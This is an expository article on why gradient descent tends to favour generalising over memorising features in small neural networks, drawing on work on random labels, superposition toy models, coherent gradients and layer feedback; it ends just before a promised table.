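# How training dynamics select generalising over memorising features in small neural networks

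## What are generalising and memorising features?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using a collection of examples. In classification, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "dog". A network has fitted its training examples if it labels them correctly, and it generalises if it also correctly labels examples it was not trained on. Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, so many different weight settings fit the same examples perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, nevertheless tends to reach settings that generalise. Researchers still dispute why, but they can calculate part of the answer in small networks.

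### A two-layer network and its training

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, study a network with two layers of weights. For a single output it has essentially this form:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{H} a_i\,h_i(x), \qquad h_i(x)=\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

The input $x$ is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each hidden unit $h_i$ computes a weighted sum of the input using its incoming weights $w_i$, applies a fixed function $\sigma$, and passes on the result, scaled by its outgoing weight $a_i$. The function $\sigma$ is often the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, which is zero unless the weighted sum $z$ is positive.

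Training needs a measure of error. The residual is the part of the target $y$ that the network has not yet fitted, and the squared loss averages its square over the $n$ training examples:

$$r(x)=y(x)-f(x), \qquad L=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r(x_k)^2$$

Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly moves all of them (collectively $\theta$) a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With step size $\eta$, the rule is

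$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Theorists usually let the steps become infinitely small. Training then turns into a differential equation, gradient flow, which is easier to solve:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla L(\theta)$$

Kunin and colleagues point out that hidden units in such a network interact during training only through the residual, which is the error left after what all the units together have fitted so far. Each unit's weights change in response to that error.

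### Two kinds of feature

A feature is a property of the input that one or more hidden units respond to. A generalising feature predicts the label on both the training examples and new examples from the same source. A memorising feature identifies one or a few training examples and doesn't help on new ones. For example, a unit that responds only to one training photograph can correct the network's answer on that photograph but not on any others.

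The definition depends on the phrase "from the same source". Statistical learning theory, the classical mathematics of the subject, assumes that training examples and new examples are drawn independently from one unknown probability distribution. Suppose that every picture of a horse in some archive carries the same photographer's mark. A feature that responds to the mark generalises perfectly within the archive but fails on horse pictures from other sources, and nothing inside the network distinguishes it from a feature that responds to manes.

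### Why capacity does not settle the matter

The classical explanation of generalisation relied on a model family's capacity, roughly the range of labellings it can fit. A model with little capacity cannot fit arbitrary labels, so if it fits the training data it has probably learned a real pattern. In 2016, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, tested whether this could explain why neural networks generalise. They replaced the true labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones, and trained the same networks with the same settings as for the true labels. The accuracies below, in per cent, come from runs without weight decay or artificially varied copies of the images, and guessing gives 10 per cent.

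| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: new images | Random labels: training | Random labels: new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

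The last row shows the kind of network defined above, but with ten outputs. It fits random labels almost as well as the true ones, and the random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. The networks evidently learn the remaining regularity and also memorise the exceptions.

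*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the set of functions gradient descent can reach does not have low capacity, even if it is only a small part of what a network could express. If its capacity were low, training on random labels would have left errors on the training set. The classical theorems still hold, but they no longer explain why the network succeeds. They require low capacity to guarantee success whatever the source of the data, and a learner can succeed on a particular source without that guarantee.

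Weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero during training, does not explain generalisation either. Switching it on changed the one-hidden-layer network's accuracy on new images from 50.51 to 50.39 per cent. That leaves inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to pick some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Many accounts describe this bias as a preference for simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function with generalisation, so calling a function simple does not explain why it generalises. Their objection is a good reason to look at what the hidden units come to represent, and how.

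### Both kinds of feature in one toy model

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues produced both kinds of feature in one very small network. They built on *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which showed that small networks can represent more features than they have hidden units, an arrangement called superposition. They restricted the training set to $T$ examples and varied $T$, whereas the earlier work assumed unlimited data.

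The task is to compress an input and reconstruct it. Each input has 10,000 coordinates. Every coordinate is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a typical input has about ten non-zero entries; the experimenters then rescale it to length 1. The network has only two hidden units, and it uses the same weight matrix $W$ to compress and to reconstruct:

$$h=Wx, \qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

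Here $b$ is a list of adjustable offsets. With two hidden units, the network maps each input to a point in a plane, so we can draw what it has stored. A feature in this model is a direction in that plane and involves both units.

With few training examples, the positions of the 10,000 input coordinates are scattered without a pattern, while the training examples sit at the $T$ corners of a regular polygon.

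A short calculation shows why a polygon is enough to memorise. Two random examples share a non-zero coordinate only about once in a hundred pairs, so suppose that no two of them do. Place example $X_j$ at corner $h_j$ of a polygon of radius $R$ by choosing $W=\sum_j h_jX_j^{\top}$. If the input is $X_i$, then before the offset and the ReLU the network produces a mixture of all the stored examples, in which $X_j$ has weight $R^2\cos\theta_{ij}$, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two corners. Now set the offsets to subtract $R^2\cos(2\pi/T)$ times each stored example. The ReLU then removes every example except $X_i$, which comes back multiplied by $R^2(1-\cos(2\pi/T))$. That factor equals 1 when

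$$R^2=\frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/T)}$$

The network can therefore reproduce any number of such examples exactly, given unlimited numerical precision. However, $R$ grows roughly in proportion to $T$, because neighbouring corners get closer together and separating them takes larger weights.

With many training examples, the network instead represents five of the 10,000 input coordinates as the corners of a pentagon and largely ignores the other 9,995. Training examples no longer have their own positions. Most contain at most one of the five coordinates, and their position depends on which one, if any, they contain. The five features work equally well on new inputs, so they generalise, although they let the network reconstruct only five of the 10,000 coordinates.

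To follow the change, Henighan and colleagues measured how much of the plane each training example has to itself:

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat h_i\cdot h_j)^2}$$

where $\hat h_i$ is $h_i$ scaled to length 1. In a regular polygon every example gets $2/T$, which is what they found for small $T$. The same measure applied to input coordinates is tiny for small training sets and large for exactly five coordinates once the set is big enough. In between, from roughly 700 to 5,000 examples, neither description fits, and the error on new inputs rises before it falls. A rise of this kind, followed by a second fall, goes by the name of double descent. At its peak the loss was about 1.01. Since every input has length 1, a network that always outputs zeros would score exactly 1, so in the middle range the trained network does slightly worse than one that outputs nothing.

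Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose replication appears with the paper, found the same three ranges, but at different dataset sizes. The middle range began near 100 examples and ended near 20,000, and losses within it reached 5,000. Neither he nor the original team could find the cause of the discrepancy. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student at Tübingen, cut the number of input coordinates tenfold, made the inputs less sparse, and still saw double descent. The switch therefore looks robust, but its exact location depends on something nobody has identified.

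Jermyn also asked what determines when the switch happens. Stronger weight decay did not bring it forward, as would be expected if memorising stops because weight decay limits how far the polygon can stretch. Instead, the switch came when each input coordinate had appeared about ten times in the training set. This held across a wide range of sparsities, though less cleanly in networks with more hidden units. He then repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000. The network gave that example its own corner in place of a fifth generalising feature, alongside the other four.

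Whether "memorising" is the right word for the polygon is debatable. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the data can be described either as 10,000 rare properties or as $T$ properties that each occur in exactly one example. When $T$ is smaller than 10,000, the second description fits the data equally well with fewer properties, and nothing in the training data indicates which description the experimenters used to generate the inputs. A reply noted that only the solution based on input coordinates beats chance on new inputs. That is correct, and it is why the polygon counts as memorising under the definition above, but applying this test requires knowing how the inputs are generated. The objection is strong when the training set is small. Five examples together contain about fifty of the 10,000 coordinates, so a new input will usually share none with them, and there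 is little general structure to learn. The experiment shows both kinds of feature, but it is weaker evidence that training favours one of them, because at most training set sizes the data largely determine which kind the network learns.

### One network, both kinds

Jermyn's repeated example suggests that the two kinds of feature can coexist. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a related network, which has two layers, uses ReLUs and removes noise from its inputs. If the network has at least as many hidden units as there are training examples, and the examples are well separated, the loss has a local minimum at which each active unit's incoming weights are a rescaled copy of one training example. If it has far fewer units than examples, and the examples form tight clusters, there is a local minimum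 at which the weights capture the main directions of variation within each cluster. Training sets with duplicates give a mixture, in which some units store the duplicated examples and others describe the well-sampled clusters. The theorem shows that these solutions exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. Gradient descent did find them in the paper's experiments, where a network trained on five photographs of faces stored the faces and one trained on 10,000 did not.

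Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, treat both generalising and memorising as goals. In their model, a fixed rule generates most of the training labels, and a random fraction $\varepsilon$ are "facts" with no pattern behind them. They measure a learner's error on the rule for new inputs and its error on the stored facts. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a model without hidden units had to trade one error off against the other at every strength of weight penalty. A model equivalent to an infinitely wide layer of random ReLU units fitted nearly all the facts and still followed the rule well, so memorising some examples does not rule out generalising from the rest. However, the hidden features in this calculation stay fixed, and training only determines how to combine them.

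### Lazy and rich training

How much hidden features change during training depends heavily on the initialisation scale, which is the size of the random starting weights. In the lazy regime, the features barely change and the network mainly learns how to combine them. In the rich regime, they change substantially. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which argues for solving simplified networks first, explains the difference by the size of the initial weights relative to the target, the output the network has to produce. If the weights are relatively large, a tiny adjustment to each is enough to fit the data, so training finishes before any unit has changed much. If they are small, units must grow a lot, and some can grow much more than others.

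In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) illustrate this by training a network of 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. They vary a constant that multiplies the output, which has a similar effect to varying the initialisation scale. When the constant is 0.1, the incoming weights grow and gather around the three directions the smaller network uses. When it is 30, they hardly move, though the loss still falls.

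Lazy training also has an inductive bias, but the architecture and random initial weights determine it before training starts. If gradient descent can turn an indifferent feature into a generalising one, it must do so in the rich regime. Movement between the regimes also matters for grokking, in which a network starts to perform well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. Some researchers doubt that gradient descent explains why networks generalise. According to the volume hypothesis, most weight settings that fit the training data generalise, whichever optimiser finds them.

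### Why theorists study small networks

Every weight and gradient in a neural network can be measured, but Simon and colleagues see networks as hard to analyse because so many parts influence one another at once. Physicists facing a similar problem began with the hydrogen atom, and learning theorists look for networks small or regular enough to solve. Some remove the function $\sigma$, which makes the output a linear function of the input. Training is still non-linear because the weights multiply one another, but it can be solved exactly under suitable assumptions. Nam and colleagues argue that much of the behaviour of large networks already appears in these linear networks, though they concede that explaining some phenomena may require $\sigma$.

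These models leave out a lot. Their inputs are usually random numbers with none of the structure of images or language, they have only one or two layers, and gradient flow omits the noise from training on small batches. Simon and colleagues say that each existing non-linear toy model captures one part of the problem, and that no framework joins them. They also expect a theory that suits realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. If they are right, results may not transfer in either direction, and a mechanism worked out in a small network has to be tested again in a large one before anyone relies on it there.

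## Why does a feature shared by many examples get a stronger push?

The loss is an average over the $N$ training examples, so its gradient is also an average, with one term per example. Each term gives the change in the weights that would most quickly reduce the error on that example. Averaging divides every term by $N$, so a change that would help only one example gets a small push, but the terms add up when the same change would help many examples.

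### One shared feature and many private ones

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, analyse this in a model with no hidden units, $f(x)=\sum_j w_jx_j$. The model has six input coordinates and is trained on four examples, each labelled $+1$ or $-1$. The sixth coordinate is a generalising feature, because it always equals the label. Each example also has a private coordinate, a memorising feature that equals the example's label and is zero in every other example. The model could fit the training data with either kind of feature.

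Gradient flow changes each weight at the rate

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} r(x_k)\,x_{k,j}$$

where $x_{k,j}$ is coordinate $j$ of example $k$. All weights start at zero and the examples differ only in sign and in which private coordinate they use, so the residual has the same size $r$ on each of them. Write $c$ for the shared weight and $p$ for each private weight. Then

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=r,\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{r}{N},\qquad r=1-c-p$$

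The shared weight receives the full signal and each private weight receives a quarter of it. Since $c$ always grows $N$ times as fast as $p$, and training ends when $c+p=1$, the final weights are

$$c=\frac{N}{N+1},\qquad p=\frac{1}{N+1}$$

With four training examples, the shared coordinate contributes 0.8 of the correct output and each example's private coordinate contributes 0.2. A new example has the shared coordinate but a private coordinate that never appeared in training, so the model outputs 0.8 of the correct value. With 100 training examples, it would output 0.99 of the correct value.

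Chatterjee and Zielinski compare this with a "random" dataset in which the sixth coordinate is always zero. Each private weight then has to reach 1 by itself. The model still fits all four training examples, but it outputs zero on the new one. The residual also shrinks at a rate of $1/4$ instead of $5/4$, so the same reduction in error takes five times as long.

A feature present in $k$ of the $N$ examples gets a push of $k/N$, so its advantage increases smoothly with the number of examples that share it. The push depends only on the training examples, so a photographer's mark that appears on every horse picture gets as strong a push as the mane.

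### Memorisation adds up too

Comparing the shared feature with one private feature overstates its advantage, because the model memorises with all its private features at once. Each private feature contributes $r/N$ to the gradient, in its own direction. Together the $N$ contributions make up a component of length

$$\sqrt{N\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^2}=\frac{r}{\sqrt N}$$

In a network with hidden units, the push also depends on how a unit spreads its incoming weights. Suppose a unit simply outputs its weighted sum, and its incoming weight vector has length 1. If all the weight is on the shared feature, the unit outputs the correct label on every example, and its outgoing weight initially gets a push of 1. If all the weight is on one private feature, the unit outputs the correct label on one example and zero on the others, and the push is $1/N$. If the weight is spread evenly over all $N$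 private features, the unit outputs $1/\sqrt N$ times the correct label on every training example, and the push is $1/\sqrt N$. With 10,000 examples, the three pushes are 1, 0.0001 and 0.01. The unit that has memorised the whole training set gets a push 100 times larger than the unit that has memorised a single example.

The distinction matters most when the shared feature is faint. In the model without hidden units, if the shared coordinate is only a tenth as large as the private ones, its weight grows at $0.1r$ and its contribution to the output at $0.01r$, because the coordinate multiplies both the weight's gradient and the weight itself. The same calculation as before gives the following results.

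| Training examples | Growth of the shared weight relative to one private weight | Share of each training answer that comes from the shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 30 | 3 | 23% |
| 100 | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 99% |

With between 10 and 100 examples, the shared weight grows faster than any single private weight, but the private features together still account for most of the fit.

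### The coherent gradients hypothesis

In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) proposed that neural networks generalise because similar examples produce similar gradients, which reinforce one another when averaged. On this hypothesis, the weights change fastest in directions that help many examples at once. If the examples have nothing in common, the network has to memorise them individually.

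The argument that learning carries over from training examples to new ones relies on algorithmic stability. A learning procedure is stable if replacing one training example barely changes what it learns, and stable procedures generalise. When a thousand examples contribute to a change in the weights, removing one of them makes little difference, whereas a change that comes from a single example disappears when that example is removed.

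To measure agreement between gradients, Chatterjee and Zielinski define coherence. For $m$ examples with gradients $g_1,\dots,g_m$ and average gradient $\bar g$, it is

$$\alpha=\frac{\lVert \bar g\rVert^2}{\frac1m\sum_i\lVert g_i\rVert^2}$$

They usually report $m\alpha$, which they interpret as the number of examples, including itself, that a typical example helps at a given step. It is 1 if all the gradients are at right angles and $m$ if they are identical. If every gradient consists of the same shared part plus a private part, and the shared part accounts for a fraction $f$ of its squared length, then

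$$m\alpha=1+(m-1)f$$

In the four-example model $f=1/2$, so each example helps 2.5 examples.

They then trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured coherence on a sample of 50,000 examples. Coherence peaked at about 40 and stayed near 20 while the loss was falling. When they replaced the photographs with random pixels, the network still fitted the training set, but coherence mostly stayed below 5. If the formula above applied exactly, a coherence of 20, out of a possible 50,000, would mean that the shared part was only 0.04 per cent of each gradient's squared length. It would still be about 95 per cent of the average gradient's squared length, because averaging cancels most of what is private to each example.

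Chatterjee and Zielinski also prove an upper bound on the gap between performance on training data and on new data, and this bound shrinks as coherence rises. They describe the bound as extremely loose, and coherence affects it strongly only when $\alpha$ is close to 1, far above the measured values, so the support for the hypothesis comes from experiments.

### Experiments with wrong labels

Chatterjee trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 ReLU units on MNIST, which has 60,000 small training images of handwritten digits. He shuffled the labels of 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the images. Shuffling 25 per cent left about 77.5 per cent of the labels correct, because some shuffled images received the correct label by chance. The network eventually fitted every version perfectly, but it learned correctly labelled images faster than wrongly labelled ones.

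Chatterjee also estimated how much each group contributed to the fall in the loss. At 25 and 50 per cent noise, the correctly labelled images contributed more at first, and the wrongly labelled ones contributed more once the network had fitted the others. There was no such crossover when he assigned images to the two groups at random. There was also none at 75 per cent noise. He suggests this was because there were so many wrongly labelled images that their weak gradients added up to more than the strong ones, which is an example of the $1/\sqrt N$ effect. Per image, the correctly labelled ones still contributed more over the first ten steps, though he considered the statistical evidence for this modest.

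These measurements fit the hypothesis but don't establish cause and effect, so Chatterjee changed gradient descent to test it. For each weight, he took the 100 gradients in a batch and replaced the $c$ largest and $c$ smallest with the nearest remaining value. This weakens any change that only a few examples support. When $c$ was 2 or more, training accuracy never exceeded the share of correct labels, so the network had largely stopped memorising the wrong ones. When $c$ was large, it also fit the correct ones less well.

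Storing a gradient for every example takes too much memory on ImageNet, so Chatterjee and Zielinski averaged the gradients in three groups of 256 images and used the median of the three averages for each weight. They tested this on a training set in which half the images were random noise. With ordinary averaging, the network fitted all the images, and its accuracy was 77.13 percentage points higher on training images than on new ones. With the median, the network learned the real images but not the noise, and the gap was 25.90 points. When all the images were noise, the network trained with the median learned nothing.

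This is good evidence that networks memorise noise through changes that few examples support. On clean ImageNet, however, the median reduced the gap only from 47.15 to 43.34 points. Some memorisation may have survived, since a median of three large groups is a crude filter. Much of the remaining gap may also come from patterns that many training photographs share but new ones do not. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

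Easily learned examples are easy because they are trained alongside similar ones, not because their individual gradients are larger. When Chatterjee and Zielinski trained the network on one image at a time, images that it normally learns early took no fewer steps than images it normally learns late. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training with step sizes near the limit of stability. In this regime, a group of outlying examples had an advantage when they were all displaced in the same direction, but lost it when each was displaced equally far in a random direction.

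The simple model also predicts that memorising starts immediately, since private weights grow from the first step, but proceeds slowly. This agrees with *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (2021), which found that networks learn easy and difficult examples at the same time, but the difficult ones more slowly. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues also observed, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, that networks tend to learn the most memorised examples later in training.

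### Coherence without generalisation

The main difficulty for the hypothesis is that coherence can be high even when there is nothing to generalise. Chatterjee and Zielinski found that AlexNet, an older and shallower image classifier, reached a coherence of 40 when trained on random pixels, as high as ResNet-50 on real photographs. Coherence was high in the later layers but only about 1 in the first, where the examples pulled the weights in unrelated directions. The later layers were probably coherent because they could treat all the images alike once the first layer had memorised them. If so, measuring coherence only for the whole network misses the memorising in the first layer.

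Coherence is even higher when real photographs are given completely random labels. In *Making Coherence Out of Nothing At All* (2020), the same two researchers were surprised to find that it reached the hundreds. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues help to explain this in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020). They show that networks trained on random labels still align their weights with the principal components of the images, the directions in which the images vary most. Randomising the labels leaves the structure of the inputs intact, and a network can use that structure to memorise. Examples can therefore share a feature that does not help predict the labels of new ones.

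Assessments of the hypothesis vary. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) describes earlier experiments, which suppressed weak gradient directions, as the hypothesis's first large-scale confirmation. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) is more cautious and quotes Chatterjee and Zielinski's own description of the link between gradient alignment and generalisation as "complicated".

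The hypothesis also leaves open which examples will have similar gradients, which depends on the architecture and the current weights as well as the data. Chatterjee notes that this similarity is mostly unrelated to the task at first and adapts to it during training. He suggests that this could explain why networks generalise badly from some deliberately constructed starting weights. With those weights, similar images produce dissimilar gradients, so the network fits them separately. If so, the averaging argument works only when the architecture and initialisation already produce similar gradients for examples that share useful features.

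### Random labels in a linear network

Two years before Chatterjee's paper, Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, had calculated why random labels are slow to learn. They studied a two-layer network without the function $\sigma$, trained on the outputs of a simpler linear network plus noise. Any linear map splits into independent modes, each of which links one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output with a certain strength. If the network's initial weights line up with the modes of the training data, each mode grows separately from a small value $\epsilon$ to its final strength $\hat s$. It gets halfway at time

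$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2\hat s}\ln\!\left(\frac{\hat s}{\epsilon}-1\right)$$

where $\tau$ is one divided by the learning rate. Apart from the logarithm, which arises because the two layers grow together, the learning time is inversely proportional to the strength of the mode.

Replacing the outputs with random numbers of the same overall variance leaves the sum of the modes' squared strengths unchanged, but spreads a signal that was concentrated in one mode over all of them. If $K$ modes share it equally, each has $1/\sqrt K$ of the original strength. For example, with 100 inputs, 50 outputs and a noiseless signal in a single mode, a typical mode after randomisation has about 0.14 of the original strength. The strongest has about 0.24, so even that one takes roughly four times as long to learn as the original mode. Lampinen and Ganguli's simulations with random starting weights followed the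 theory closely, with a short delay while the network aligned with the right modes.

The theory also shows that a pattern can run through the whole training set and still be too weak to find. With 100 inputs, 50 outputs and the noise scaled to 1, a mode weaker than about 0.84 does not show up in the leading modes of the training data. Gradient descent then has no signal from that mode to amplify, and stopping training early does not help.

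When Lampinen and Ganguli put non-linear units back, networks still learned strong modes first but started overfitting sooner. They suggest that noise can "stow away" on a strong mode once the network has learned it, which cannot happen in a linear network. Treating shared and private features separately is therefore only an approximation in non-linear networks. Lampinen's later essay, *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, keeps the basic explanation that solutions applying to more examples get more frequent and more consistent gradient updates.

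### Are there partly general circuits to reinforce?

In *Hypothesis*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, Quintin Pope (2022) applied the idea to circuits, which are groups of weights that together carry out a computation. Suppose a network has to memorise two examples. It could use a separate circuit for each, or one circuit for both. Pope argued that gradient descent will favour the combined circuit, because both examples reinforce it, while training on other examples tends to degrade a circuit that only one example supports.

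Both solutions only memorise. Pope called a circuit "general" if it gives correct answers on many training examples, whether or not it works on new ones. He argued that the network comes to generalise because circuits keep merging until the only way to cover more examples is to represent the underlying rule. His example was multiplication modulo $p$, where the answer is the remainder after dividing $xy$ by $p$. A circuit that computes $xy$ is right whenever the product is below $p$, and one that computes $xy-p$ is right for products from $p$ to $2p-1$. Each covers many cases, including some outside the training set, so the network could build the full rule from such circuits in stages. Pope thought the hypothesis was probably true but hadn't tested it.

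He offered it as an explanation of grokking. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought instead that the network drifts after memorising until it comes across the general solution, then quickly becomes confident in it. In the comments, Shah agreed that most networks probably learn by merging shallow circuits into more general ones. But he thought that grokking occurs precisely when no partly general circuits are available, so the network has to go directly from memorising to the true rule. In tasks like that, the push towards shared features has no intermediate circuits to strengthen.

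Shah predicted that if the network has already found the general solution and only small gradients hold it back, raising the learning rate a hundredfold should make the rest of grokking a hundred times faster. Tom Lieberum tested this on modular addition. A hundredfold increase ruined accuracy, but a tenfold increase shortened the grokking stage from about 1,700 steps to 150. Shah initially took this as fairly strong evidence for his view. Pope's own runs gave less clear results. Accuracy collapsed after each increase, and the network later generalised fully at fifty times the original rate but not at ten times. Lieberum then tried a harder task, combining permutations of five objects, and found that raising the rate never helped. On modular division, small increases helped, but so did a higher rate from the start, and Shah gave up the prediction after these results.

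The experiments didn't settle whether partly general circuits exist, since both accounts are consistent with faster learning at a higher rate. Shah's side observation about Lieberum's addition task is more informative. When the network had just fitted the training set, its accuracy on held-out sums was already close to one half, which is about what a network would score if it had learned only that $x+y$ equals $y+x$. That would be a partly general solution, although much simpler than the ones Pope had in mind.

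The calculation for the linear model shows another gap in Pope's argument. Every push is proportional to the residual, which is close to zero once private features have fitted the training set. The push on the shared feature is then also close to zero, however many examples support it. Something else has to gradually remove the memorising circuits, and Pope relied on weight decay and the randomness of small training batches to do so.

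### A lead that stays the same size

Averaging does not increase the shared feature's relative lead, even while the residual is large. In Chatterjee and Zielinski's linear model, the shared weight is four times each private weight both after the first step and at the end, and coherence stays at 2.5 throughout. But in ResNet-50 trained on real photographs, coherence rose from about 1 to about 40 within the first few passes through the data. It also rose on random pixels, though much less, so generalising features cannot explain all of the increase.

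The initial lead can be small, too. With 10,000 training examples, a unit that detects a useful feature present in 2 per cent of them gets a push of 0.02 on its outgoing weight, only twice the 0.01 for a unit that has memorised the entire training set. If the incoming weights stay fixed, nothing widens this ratio, and it will probably shrink because the useful feature's push fades as the network fits the examples that contain it. A two-to-one lead can become near-total dominance only if a feature's growth depends on how far it has already grown, as it does when both layers of weights are trained together.

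## How does feedback between layers turn a small lead into a large one?

In a network with two layers of weights, a feature reaches the output through an incoming weight and an outgoing weight, and its contribution depends on their product. Changing one weight therefore affects the output more when the other is large. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so growth in either weight speeds up growth in the other, a process called layer feedback.

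### Growth in proportion to size

Take a path from one input feature to the output, through a hidden unit that simply passes on its weighted sum. Let $a$ be the incoming weight, $b$ the outgoing weight and $c=ab$ their product. If the feature has value $x_k$ in training example $k$, the path adds $cx_k$ to the output. The push on the path depends on how strongly the feature correlates with the residual $r_k$:

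$$q=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N} r_k\,x_k$$

Gradient flow then gives

$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,q,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,q,\qquad \frac{dc}{dt}=(a^2+b^2)\,q$$

If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and the last equation becomes

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=2c\,q$$

In a one-layer model the growth rate does not depend on $c$, which is why a lead there stays the same size. With two layers, $c$ grows exponentially while $q$ is roughly constant, so the ratio between two features changes over time:

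$$\frac{c_1(t)}{c_2(t)}=\frac{c_1(0)}{c_2(0)}\,e^{2(q_1-q_2)t}$$

A constant difference in push between two features therefore makes the ratio of their sizes keep growing. If their pushes are equal, the ratio stays the same, so a feature that starts ten times larger stays ten times larger.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these equations for a whole training run. They studied linear networks with uncorrelated inputs, whose starting weights line up with the modes of the data (the independent input-output patterns described above). A mode of strength $s$ then has $q=s-c$, and the solution is

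$$c(t)=\frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{c_0}-1\right)e^{-2st}}$$

where $c_0$ is the starting value. The curve is S-shaped. Almost nothing happens at first because both weights are tiny, then $c$ rises steeply, and it levels off as the residual runs out.

In a one-layer model that starts at zero, a mode of strength $s$ follows $c(t)=s(1-e^{-t})$. It rises fastest at the beginning, and at any moment the model has learned the same fraction of every mode, strong or weak. A two-layer model learns strong modes sooner than weak ones. Suppose one mode has strength 1, another has strength 0.5, and both start at 0.0001. The strong mode is half learned at time 4.6, when the weak one has reached only 2 per cent of its final strength. The weak mode is half learned at time 8.5.

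Saxe and colleagues tested the formula under less convenient conditions by training networks from small random weights on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output properties arranged in a tree-like hierarchy. The linear network's learning curves were close to the theory, with a delay while the modes disentangled. A network with a smooth S-shaped function in its hidden units behaved similarly, though the researchers warn that this probably depends on the task.

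The network eventually learns the weak mode. When modes are uncorrelated, learning one doesn't reduce the error left for the others, so feedback changes only the order in which the network learns them. Feedback can change the final solution when several features could explain the same part of the target, or when training stops early.

### The dynamical feedback principle

The size of one layer's weights sets how fast the other layers change, a general effect that Nam and colleagues call the dynamical feedback principle. They describe the result as "rich-get-richer" and use it to explain stage-like training, in which a network learns one feature almost completely before the next becomes noticeable. The loss stays flat while every remaining feature is still small, and drops when one of them grows rapidly.

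They illustrate this with a network that has to learn many parity tasks. In each task the network must report whether a particular small set of input bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and some tasks appear far more often than others. Their simplified model treats each task as a ready-made feature $g_k(x)$ with its own pair of weights:

$$f(x)=\sum_k a_k b_k\,g_k(x)$$

Calibrated on the first task alone, this model predicted when a two-layer ReLU network would learn the others. The network learned more frequent tasks earlier, as expected if a task's frequency determines how strongly training pushes the network to learn it. Because the model starts with the right features in place, the experiment supports its explanation of timing but not an explanation of how hidden units find those features.

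The principle also does not imply that fast-growing features generalise. Nam's doctoral thesis on the same ideas, *Inductive Bias from Layerwise Structure and Backpropagation in Neural Networks* (2024), reports a strong correlation between the amount of amplification and performance on new data across various training settings, but leaves explaining it to future work.

### A two-to-one lead, worked through

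Suppose every training example has target 1 and contains a shared feature and exactly one of two private features, all with value 1. Each private feature appears in half of the examples. Let $G$ be the shared feature's contribution to the output and $M$ the contribution of the private feature present. By symmetry, $M$ is the same for both private features, so the residual is $r=1-G-M$ on every example.

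The shared feature gets a push of $r$ and each private feature gets $r/2$. In a one-layer model, $G$ therefore gains twice as much as $M$, as in Chatterjee and Zielinski's model with two training examples. If both start at 0.01, they gain 0.98 in total and finish at $G=0.66$ and $M=0.34$.

Now give each feature its own two-layer path, with equal incoming and outgoing weights at the start. Layer feedback then gives

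$$\frac{dG}{dt}=2Gr,\qquad \frac{dM}{dt}=Mr$$

Dividing one by the other removes both time and the residual. The logarithm of $G$ grows twice as fast as the logarithm of $M$, and if both start at $\epsilon$,

$$\frac{G}{\epsilon}=\left(\frac{M}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

Training stops when $G+M=1$. Substituting $G=M^2/\epsilon$ gives a quadratic equation with the solution

$$M=\frac{-\epsilon+\sqrt{\epsilon^2+4\epsilon}}{2}$$

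For $\epsilon=0.01$ this gives $M=0.095$ and $G=0.905$. The table shows the final values for other starting points.

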